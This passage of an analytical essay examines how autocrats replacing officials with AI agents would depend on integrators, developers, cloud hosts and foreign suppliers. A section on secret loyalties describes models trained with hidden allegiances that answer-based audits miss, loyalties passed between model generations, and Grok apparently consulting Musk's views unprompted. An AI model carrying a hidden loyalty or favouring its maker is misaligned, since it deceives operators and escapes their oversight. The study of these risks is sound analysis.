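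The same interview helps explain why an official might turn against a ruler who had not dismissed him. In many post-Soviet offices, salaries are low and officials make up the difference with bribes, so part of their income depends on who controls the state. If AI took over issuing permits, a ruler who wanted them issued honestly might be pleased, but a clerk could keep his post and salary and still lose the bribes that made up a large part of his income.

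In Belarus, more than 80 percent of the middle class worked for the state, according to Rosenfeld's data. A 2015 law taxed people without official jobs as "social parasites", including some who ran small businesses off the books. Rosenfeld traces the origins of the huge protests of 2020 to these people and to an independent trade union. State professionals were slower to join, and the president, Alexander Lukashenko, kept power. A government that replaced its clerks with AI agents would be moving them out of state employment and into the group that protested first.

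### Jobs that citizens expect

The Gulf monarchies have gone furthest in sharing out wealth through state jobs. About four in five employed Kuwaitis work for their government, while foreigners do most of the work in private firms. In March 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced 60,000 new posts in the Interior Ministry. The posts strengthened the police, but they also gave recruits an income to support their families and a reason to be grateful to the king. AI agents could do some of the recruits' work, but using them would not earn the king that gratitude.

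Cutting state jobs can also anger people who have never held one. Rosenfeld mentioned a study from before the Arab Spring in which half of the young people surveyed hoped for a public sector job. Governments in the region had by then stopped creating enough of these jobs, and Rosenfeld thinks the resulting disappointment contributed to the uprisings.

China has a similar group of applicants. Its national civil service examination on 29 November 2026 drew 3.45 million qualified applicants for 35,700 posts, or about 97 for each post, according to Global Times' *China’s ‘strictest-ever’ 2027 civil service exam draws 3.45 million* (2026). IANS's *Extraordinary rush to join China's bureaucracy* (2026) links the demand to the security of state jobs at a time when nearly 20 percent of the country's urban 16-to-24-year-olds, excluding students, were unemployed.

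The number of qualified applicants rose from 1.38 million for the 2019 examination to 3.72 million for the 2026 one, then fell by 268,000. Stricter identity checks removed some false applications, and the government offered fewer posts, so the fall does not necessarily mean that people want the jobs less. There were about 2,400 fewer posts than the year before and over 4,000 fewer than two years before, according to UDN's *中國2027國考302萬人過審 7年首度回落大減70萬人*, a Taiwanese newspaper report.

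These figures are weak evidence that China is quietly replacing officials with AI, though a ruler who was doing so might well start by hiring fewer people. The examination fills posts only in central agencies and their local branches, and the provinces recruit separately. State media put the whole government payroll at more than 50 million people in 2016, and some analysts put it at more than 64 million, according to Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. Out of 50 million, 2,400 posts are about one in 20,000. The government also has other reasons to economize. In March 2023, before it had much useful AI, it ordered central state bodies to cut their authorized posts by 5 percent and planned to reassign most of the freed posts to areas it considered more important.

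Of the 35,700 posts, 26,900 were at county level or below, and the government reserved 24,600 for new graduates. Many of these recruits will start by processing forms and files, the work AI handles best. If the leadership stopped filling these posts, it would save little in the first year but would disappoint millions of educated young people who had spent months studying for the examination.

### What dismissed officials have done

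In May 2003 the American-led occupation of Iraq removed tens of thousands of senior members of the ruling Baath party from public jobs and disbanded the army. Hundreds of thousands of men lost their incomes, and many still had weapons and military training. Some of the officers joined the insurgency, and several later became leaders of the Islamic State. Samir al-Khlifawi, a former colonel in air force intelligence, helped design the group's system of spies and local control.

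After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish government dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree, barred them from returning to public service and canceled many of their passports. The dismissed employees did not bring the government down, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won the elections of 2018 and 2023. Unlike the occupiers of Iraq, he still had a working army, police force and court system to use against anyone who resisted.

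China's central government used gentler methods in 1998, when it cut authorized posts in its ministries from about 32,000 to 17,000. It moved many of the displaced officials to state firms and associations or sent them for further training. Most of them could find another job. Officials replaced by AI would find that harder if AI were also taking over office work in private firms.

These cases differ in too many ways to show how dangerous dismissal is. In Iraq the old state had collapsed, and the Turkish government dismissed people it already considered disloyal. None of the three governments used machines to replace the people it dismissed. The cases do suggest that dismissed officials are most dangerous when they have military skills and no other way to earn a living, and when the state is too weak to control them. Clerks have fewer military skills than army officers, but some may have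 information that could harm the ruler, such as where the ruler's relatives keep their money.

### Resistance before the dismissals

Serving officials can cause trouble too, as they reportedly did with Zero Trust, a Chinese anti-corruption system that local governments began to roll back in 2019. Chen's original article in the South China Morning Post supports a more modest version of that story. The system ran in only 30 counties and cities, and the article names three that had switched it off: Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province. Ningxiang and Xiushui were still using it. A discipline official in Ningxiang said his agency was one of the few that were, so more than three places had probably switched it off.

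The developers chose poor, isolated places far from the centers of power to avoid provoking large-scale resistance. A discipline official in Xiushui said that nobody had wanted to hand over the data but officials usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Others questioned whether a machine had any legal right to search sensitive databases.

Officials may have had reasons other than self-interest for switching Zero Trust off. One researcher said that the system was usually right but explained its conclusions poorly, so a human had to work closely with it. None of the local governments told the newspaper why they had dropped it, and the claim that officials felt uncomfortable comes from unnamed researchers who had helped to build it. The punishments were also fairly mild, and most of the people it caught kept their jobs after a warning or a minor penalty.

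Whatever caused the setback, it did not last, because local officials could delay the technology but could not stop a leadership that wanted it. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes discipline inspectors using DeepSeek in their investigations. *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* (The Standard) reports that inspectors in Zhejiang province detained an official in January 2025 after AI flagged suspicious public tenders. A year later, the party's central discipline commission called for more use of technology against corruption (Yang, 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*).

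The leadership has good reason to want it, because human inspectors often spare their acquaintances. The South China Morning Post, citing an article in the commission's magazine, reported that inspectors in more than a quarter of China's counties detained no county-level cadres in a typical year. But the campaign has not reduced the number of officials. ORCA, an Indian research group that studies China, found that discipline agencies in at least 15 provinces were recruiting people to help with investigations and detentions.

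Even an honest clerk, who had little reason to obstruct Zero Trust, would have strong reason to obstruct a system that was learning to do his job. He might, for instance, leave out of his notes the exceptions he handles from memory. A promise of no layoffs might win his cooperation, but only if he believed it.

### Idle posts, payoffs and dismissals

A ruler could keep that promise by leaving officials in posts with little to do. Suppose a clerk costs 100 a year and an AI agent could do his work for 20. Keeping both would cost 120, so the ruler would pay 20 more for faster and more obedient administration. Rich states already tolerate something like this. Saudi Arabia's civil service minister said on television in 2016 that government employees did barely an hour of work a day, which many of them disputed.

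Idle officials would also worry about how long their pay would last, since they could no longer stop the work by going on strike. They might still have some influence as a large group of unhappy citizens. In September 2016 the Saudi government cut its employees' allowances to save money. It restored them the following April, after public complaints and online calls for protests, although officials said the country's finances had improved.

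Severance pay is cheaper in the long run. If a clerk earns 100 a year and the AI agent costs 20, a ruler who gave the clerk three years' salary to leave would spend 300 to save 80 a year, and would recover the money in just under four years. But a single payment does little to keep the clerk loyal once he has spent it. In March 2002, tens of thousands of former workers protested in the Chinese oil city of Daqing, where many had accepted a lump sum to give up their jobs and later decided that the terms were unfair. A pension that the ruler can stop gives him longer-lasting influence over the clerk. At half pay, the pension and the AI agent would together cost 70 a year, which still saves 30.

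The ruler could also avoid dismissing anybody by leaving posts empty when people retired. If 3 percent of the original staff left each year, halving the payroll would take about 17 years. This approach would probably meet the least resistance inside the offices, because the people who lost most would be job applicants, who have no files to withhold. It would also give him time to find out whether the AI worked.

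Dismissing officials without compensation would save 80 per clerk immediately. In selectorate theory, a ruler can do this and stay in power if he pays his few remaining supporters well. In practice, he would also need a police force strong enough to control the dismissed officials, and the police would have to trust that their own jobs were safe.

Whether a ruler dismisses the officials that AI agents replace depends heavily on his revenue. A ruler with oil income can pay idle clerks for decades, so he can use AI agents without giving up patronage. Falling revenue gives a ruler the strongest financial reason to dismiss people, but it also leaves him least able to compensate them, and they would be looking for work in a weak economy.

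## Firms and engineers who build and run the systems

A ruler who dismisses his clerks, or pays them to do nothing, still depends on the people who build and run the software that replaced them. These people are far fewer than the clerks were, but each can affect far more decisions. Suppose an AI agent fines factories for excess smoke. A factory owner then has no inspector to bribe, so he looks for someone who can change how the agent reads his sensor.

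The people who build and run a ministry's AI agent may work in any of several organizations. A developer trains the language model, and a cloud host runs it on its own computers. An integrator, often a local software company, connects the model to the ministry's files and writes the agent's standing instructions. The ministry's data office decides which records the agent can open, and an operator in the county runs it day to day. One organization may do several of these jobs.

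| Who | Can see | Can alter | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests and answers, if it also runs the model | The model's behavior in every office, through training and updates | New versions |
| Cloud host | Stored files and traffic, unless encryption hides them | Which version of the software runs | Computing power |
| Integrator | Instructions, case files and logs | Instructions, thresholds and links between databases | Repairs and licenses |
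| Ministry data office | Records going in and decisions coming out | The records themselves | Access to records |
| Operator | Individual cases | Facts he enters, and sometimes the system's sensitivity | His signature, or a warning that something is wrong |

A factory owner who wants a higher smoke limit may have the best chance with the integrator, which could raise the limit for that factory alone by editing one line of a settings file. A change by the developer would affect every office that uses the model, so somebody might notice it.

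Carelessness can do as much damage as bribery. In July 2022 an anonymous seller offered records on about a billion people, which the seller said came from the Shanghai police. Security researchers found that a page for managing the database had been open to anyone on the internet for more than a year. Alibaba's cloud hosted the database, but outsiders never learned whether the mistake was made by Alibaba, a contractor or the police.

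Suppose 50 engineers can each change the fining agent's settings alone, and each has a 1 percent chance of accepting a bribe from plotters. The chance that at least one accepts is 39 percent, and that engineer could affect all 10,000 offices. If every change needs two engineers, the chance that enough accept falls to 9 percent. If it needs three, the chance falls to 1.4 percent. These figures overstate the ruler's risk because they assume that nobody reports the plotters. But somebody also has to manage the list of engineers who can approve changes, and the plotters might need to bribe only that person.

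### Albania's AI minister

Albania offers an unusually public example of this chain, though it chooses its government in competitive elections. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI character called Diella as his minister for public procurement and promised that government tenders would become completely free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the state's services website. The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the government's computer systems, built it with Microsoft, using an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud.

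Albania's constitution does not let software hold office, so a presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. The government did not explain at the time what human oversight Diella would have or how it would stop people from manipulating the system.

In December 2025 an Albanian court put the director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, along with her deputy. The country's special anti-corruption prosecutors had requested the arrests because they suspected the two of rigging tenders, which Diella was supposed to end. The allegations concerned the agency's own contracts rather than tampering with Diella, and an arrest does not establish guilt.

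An AI system that takes no bribes can still apply criteria that a bribed official wrote. If a tender requires ten years' experience with a machine that only one local firm owns, the system can score every bid correctly and pick that firm each time. Albania's prosecutors could pursue the agency because they do not answer to the prime minister. An autocrat's prosecutors would probably wait for his permission, so he would need some other way to find out that the criteria were rigged.

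### Loyalties hidden in the model

A developer could make a system favor someone without changing the ministry's settings. Forethought compares a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy because both appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* adds that the loyalty is to a specific actor and that nobody has disclosed it to the system's operators, auditors or users. A chatbot that openly followed the ruling party's line would therefore not be secretly loyal, and neither would one that malfunctioned.

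Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also be responsible. A ruler who buys his system abroad may have more to fear from the supplier's government.

They consider it very difficult at present to train a hidden loyalty into a prominent model, because doing so takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. It would become easier if AI did the developers' jobs. An executive could then order his AI staff to make the next model loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on when it helped build its successor. By the time a ministry tested the product, the loyalty might have passed through several generations of models. This scenario requires AI that can do nearly all of a developer's research, so it gives less reason to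 distrust the systems on sale today than the integrator's settings file does.

According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, auditors cannot reliably rule out secret loyalties in AI models, because researchers have already trained models to have loyalties that tests of the models' answers failed to detect.

The paper also mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This appears to be Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as the company's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. If so, a system can come to favor its maker without anyone ordering it to. Users discovered this because Grok displayed its searches, but a ministry's inspection system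 might not show its searches to the public.

Forethought recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers. China already does this in part, though for other reasons. Weber writes that its cities and provinces have used different suppliers, and that police software often does not work with other services even in the same city. The leadership has spent 15 years trying to join these systems because it wants to see events directly instead of relying on officials' reports. Joining them would give the leadership a better view of the country, but would also give whoever maintained the combined system more power over what the leadership saw.

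### Geedge and its foreign clients

Leaked files give a rare view of how much a government can depend on its supplier. In September 2025 activists published more than 500 gigabytes of material from Geedge Networks, which sells governments equipment for monitoring and censoring the internet. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, helped found the company in 2018. Its foreign clients were Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country that the research group InterSecLab could not identify.

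Geedge sells censorship tools rather than AI officials, but an AI vendor could copy the way it divides control with its clients. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes a Geedge application that lets a client's own staff choose which tools for evading censorship to block. Geedge keeps the underlying system proprietary and updates it remotely from China. It also collects the addresses of evasion tools from all its clients in a shared database, so censors in Myanmar can quickly block a server discovered in Pakistan.

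Geedge's staff in China managed clients' systems remotely, and students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences received data about the clients' internet users, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Geedge used licensing software to limit how long clients could use its products. The French company Thales, whose subsidiary made that software, replied that Geedge's products did not need it to function. Thales was defending itself against complicity in surveillance, and its reply leaves open whether Geedge could lock out a government that stopped paying.

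*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the Geedge files do not show anyone using a backdoor to access data collected abroad. This is consistent with the findings on remote management, because a company that openly maintains a system has little need for a backdoor.

The files also suggest that Geedge depended on its own suppliers. Its researchers wanted to use language models to combine data on people's movements, contacts and browsing, and to predict what people the company considered "harmful" would do next. In the 2024 documents, they complained of "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that run AI, and moved toward older methods that need less computing. Benson and Goldstein attribute much of this to American export controls. They favor stricter controls, and their evidence for this link is mainly timing, but the complaint about chips comes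 from the company itself.

Tong and Cai found little in the leak about prices or contract terms, and no explicit instructions from the Chinese state. Officials may have given instructions by telephone or not at all. Files like these can show that an engineer was able to change a client's system, but they seldom show who could order him to do so, or what he would have done if the client and Beijing had wanted different things.

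### Suppliers who serve the wrong official

Ownership is not a much better guide to control. GoLaxy, a Beijing company that monitors public opinion and has experimented with AI-run social media accounts, denied any government affiliation, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). An institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, and Defense One (2025) reported that GoLaxy seemed to follow Beijing's security priorities, though nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. One internal document described "intelligent propaganda" as a model for future military operations. But *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) notes that companies in this business adopt the party's language to match its priorities, so the document may be as much a sales pitch as evidence of a government order.

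Ohlberg used procurement records to study the wider market for monitoring public opinion. The market grew after a 2016 central directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to public outcries. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices now pay companies to warn them when criticism starts to spread. Many vendors compete for this work, a large number of them local, and none dominates. A ruler can easily replace any one of them, which limits what it can demand from him.

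However, these vendors often work for the officials the ruler wants to watch. If the tax office pays for the software that detects complaints about the office, its director hears about them early and can quiet them before his superiors find out. The ruler may then learn less than before, even if the vendor is honest and the software is accurate.

Procurement records also contain the least information about the most sensitive work. Ohlberg writes that military and intelligence units usually do not disclose details of what they buy. Still, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found enough public contracts to study 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the Chinese military. Close to three-quarters reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts. The ownership data is self-reported, and a firm with no state shareholder may still depend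 on a single state customer.

Police in Datong issued a tender for Hikvision cameras that can recognize a person's gender, posture and clothing, according to Security Today's *China is building the world's largest AI-powered surveillance system*. Even a tender this detailed shows only what the police want to buy. It leaves out the facts that matter most here: how well the cameras work, which engineers keep a password after installation and whether anybody changes the settings informally.

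Buying from foreign suppliers involves a second government. Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance, including over $470 million in Nigeria, according to Institute of Development Studies research described in Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*. Chinese companies and banks supply or finance much of the technology, and Israeli firms provide other parts. A lender may be unable to alter the software, but it can refuse to pay for the next stage.

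Governments that lack skilled staff may need a supplier's engineers for everyday work too. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ugandan security officers had failed to get into the encrypted messages of an opposition politician, Bobi Wine, and had asked Huawei technicians for help. The technicians reportedly succeeded within days. Huawei denied the report. If it is right, employees of a foreign company learned whom the Ugandan government was spying on and could have refused to help.

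### How Beijing disciplines its companies

China's leaders have more power over their suppliers than most rulers do. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. They fined Alibaba, which Ma also co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for abusing its market position. In July 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data and security laws.

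Veitch's argument that a state cannot frighten software matters less if the state can frighten the people who make the software. Unlike an AI agent, a company's owner has money, a reputation and relatives in the country, all of which the state can threaten. Such threats work better against open defiance than against an engineer who makes a small change that neither the regulator nor the owner notices.

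The state has also bought small stakes in companies that come with special rights. In 2021 a firm owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A director can question the company's plans and report on its managers, but is unlikely to read its code.

Since March 2022 companies have had to give the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023 generative AI services that could do so have also needed a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test their models on at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers should be acceptable. This would probably catch a model that often criticized the party, but it would not catch one that behaved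 normally until a struggle to succeed the leader.

The generative AI rules apply to services for the public, so they may not cover a system that the police use only internally. The leadership could demand separate checks on such systems, and may already do so, but it would need people who can carry them out.

The officials who regulate these firms may also be corrupt. Lu Wei ran the Cyberspace Administration until 2016 and had enormous power over China's internet companies. In 2019 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for taking bribes worth 32 million yuan. The party was able to discipline its regulator, but only after he had taken bribes for about 15 years.

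Contractors can also pursue their own business in ways that harm the state. i-Soon, a private Chinese company, hacked foreign targets for the police and the Ministry of State Security. According to an American indictment from March 2025, it sometimes broke into systems on its own initiative, then tried to sell what it had stolen to security agencies in different provinces. In those cases the company chose the targets, and a bad choice could embarrass the leadership abroad, even though the agencies might welcome the data.

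Beijing's discipline makes it risky for a technology company to challenge the party in public. Its safeguards against hidden misuse of AI systems are mostly additional directors, regulators and testers, whom someone else has to watch.

### When a developer says no

Some developers have written rules against helping people seize power. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, notes that people who grab power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule applies even if the request comes from Anthropic. The company is in effect trying to build the restraint that reluctant officials have sometimes shown into its software.

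Anthropic's constitution judges whether power is legitimate partly by how someone gained it and whether courts, elections or a free press can check it. An autocrat's government would do badly on these tests, but a model that refused to issue fishing permits for that reason would mostly harm fishermen. The rule is more relevant to new attempts to concentrate power, but it depends on the model recognizing them, and models often fail to do so when the request looks like routine programming. Anthropic says the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it.

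A company can also refuse through its contracts. In February 2026 the American Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order and said the agreement kept similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures.

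The Anthropic dispute shows that a developer can refuse a powerful government, at least where it can go to court. A Chinese company in the same position would have no comparable protection. The dispute also shows how quickly a government may find another supplier, whatever the terms.

Cloud hosts can refuse too, but they may not know what their customers are doing. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data and that the newspaper's reporting had helped it find the problem. By then the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere.

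In Pakistan, a supplier's departure made little lasting difference because, as at Józefów, willing substitutes were available. The Canadian company Sandvine ended its contract there under pressure from American sanctions. Global Voices reports that Geedge began work in 2023 and improved the monitoring system Sandvine had left behind, partly by using Sandvine's equipment.

### Models that a state can run itself

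A ruler who fears the developer of his AI system can switch to an open-weight model. Such a model's developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, under a license that lets users modify it. If a ministry runs a copy on machines without an internet connection, DeepSeek cannot read the ministry's requests, change the model's behavior or switch it off.

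Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that Chinese military and police organizations are exploring DeepSeek's models, and that Chinese accounts present the models' success as a step toward "algorithmic sovereignty". This evidence is the best reply to the claim that AI would make rulers dependent on technology companies. Some powerful military institutions support using the models, while others doubt that they are useful enough.

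A single server can run one copy of R1. The model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so five chips can store the model, and a standard server with eight has memory left over for running it. A national administration would need many such servers to handle its cases, so it would still depend on the chip supplier. Benson and Goldstein write that Washington has allowed sales of the H200 to vetted Chinese customers, but that Beijing blocked the orders to encourage domestic chipmakers and gain leverage over access to better chips.

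Beijing apparently worries about hidden features in foreign chips as well as whether it can buy them. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could allow remote tracking or shutdown. Nvidia denied that the chips had any such feature.

A model that is run privately still has whatever its developer trained into it. A ministry can retrain the model but may not know what to remove. It also has to trust the developer again each time it installs a newer version.

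Open weights offer the most independence to a small autocracy that would otherwise rent a foreign system. But such a government may have few engineers who can run a large model securely. If it hires a foreign integrator, as Geedge's clients did for censorship, it escapes the developer's control but still gives outsiders access to its files and settings.

A government with enough engineers of its own can at least check that nobody has swapped the model. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from the file of weights, and changing a single weight would almost certainly change the code. If every county's copy has the same hash as the copy the ministry tested, the weights are almost certainly the same. The hash would not reveal changes to the agent's instructions or to the smoke readings it receives, so the ministry would have to check those separately. The ministry's engineers would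 still have access to the instructions and readings, and the factory owner could try to bribe one of them.
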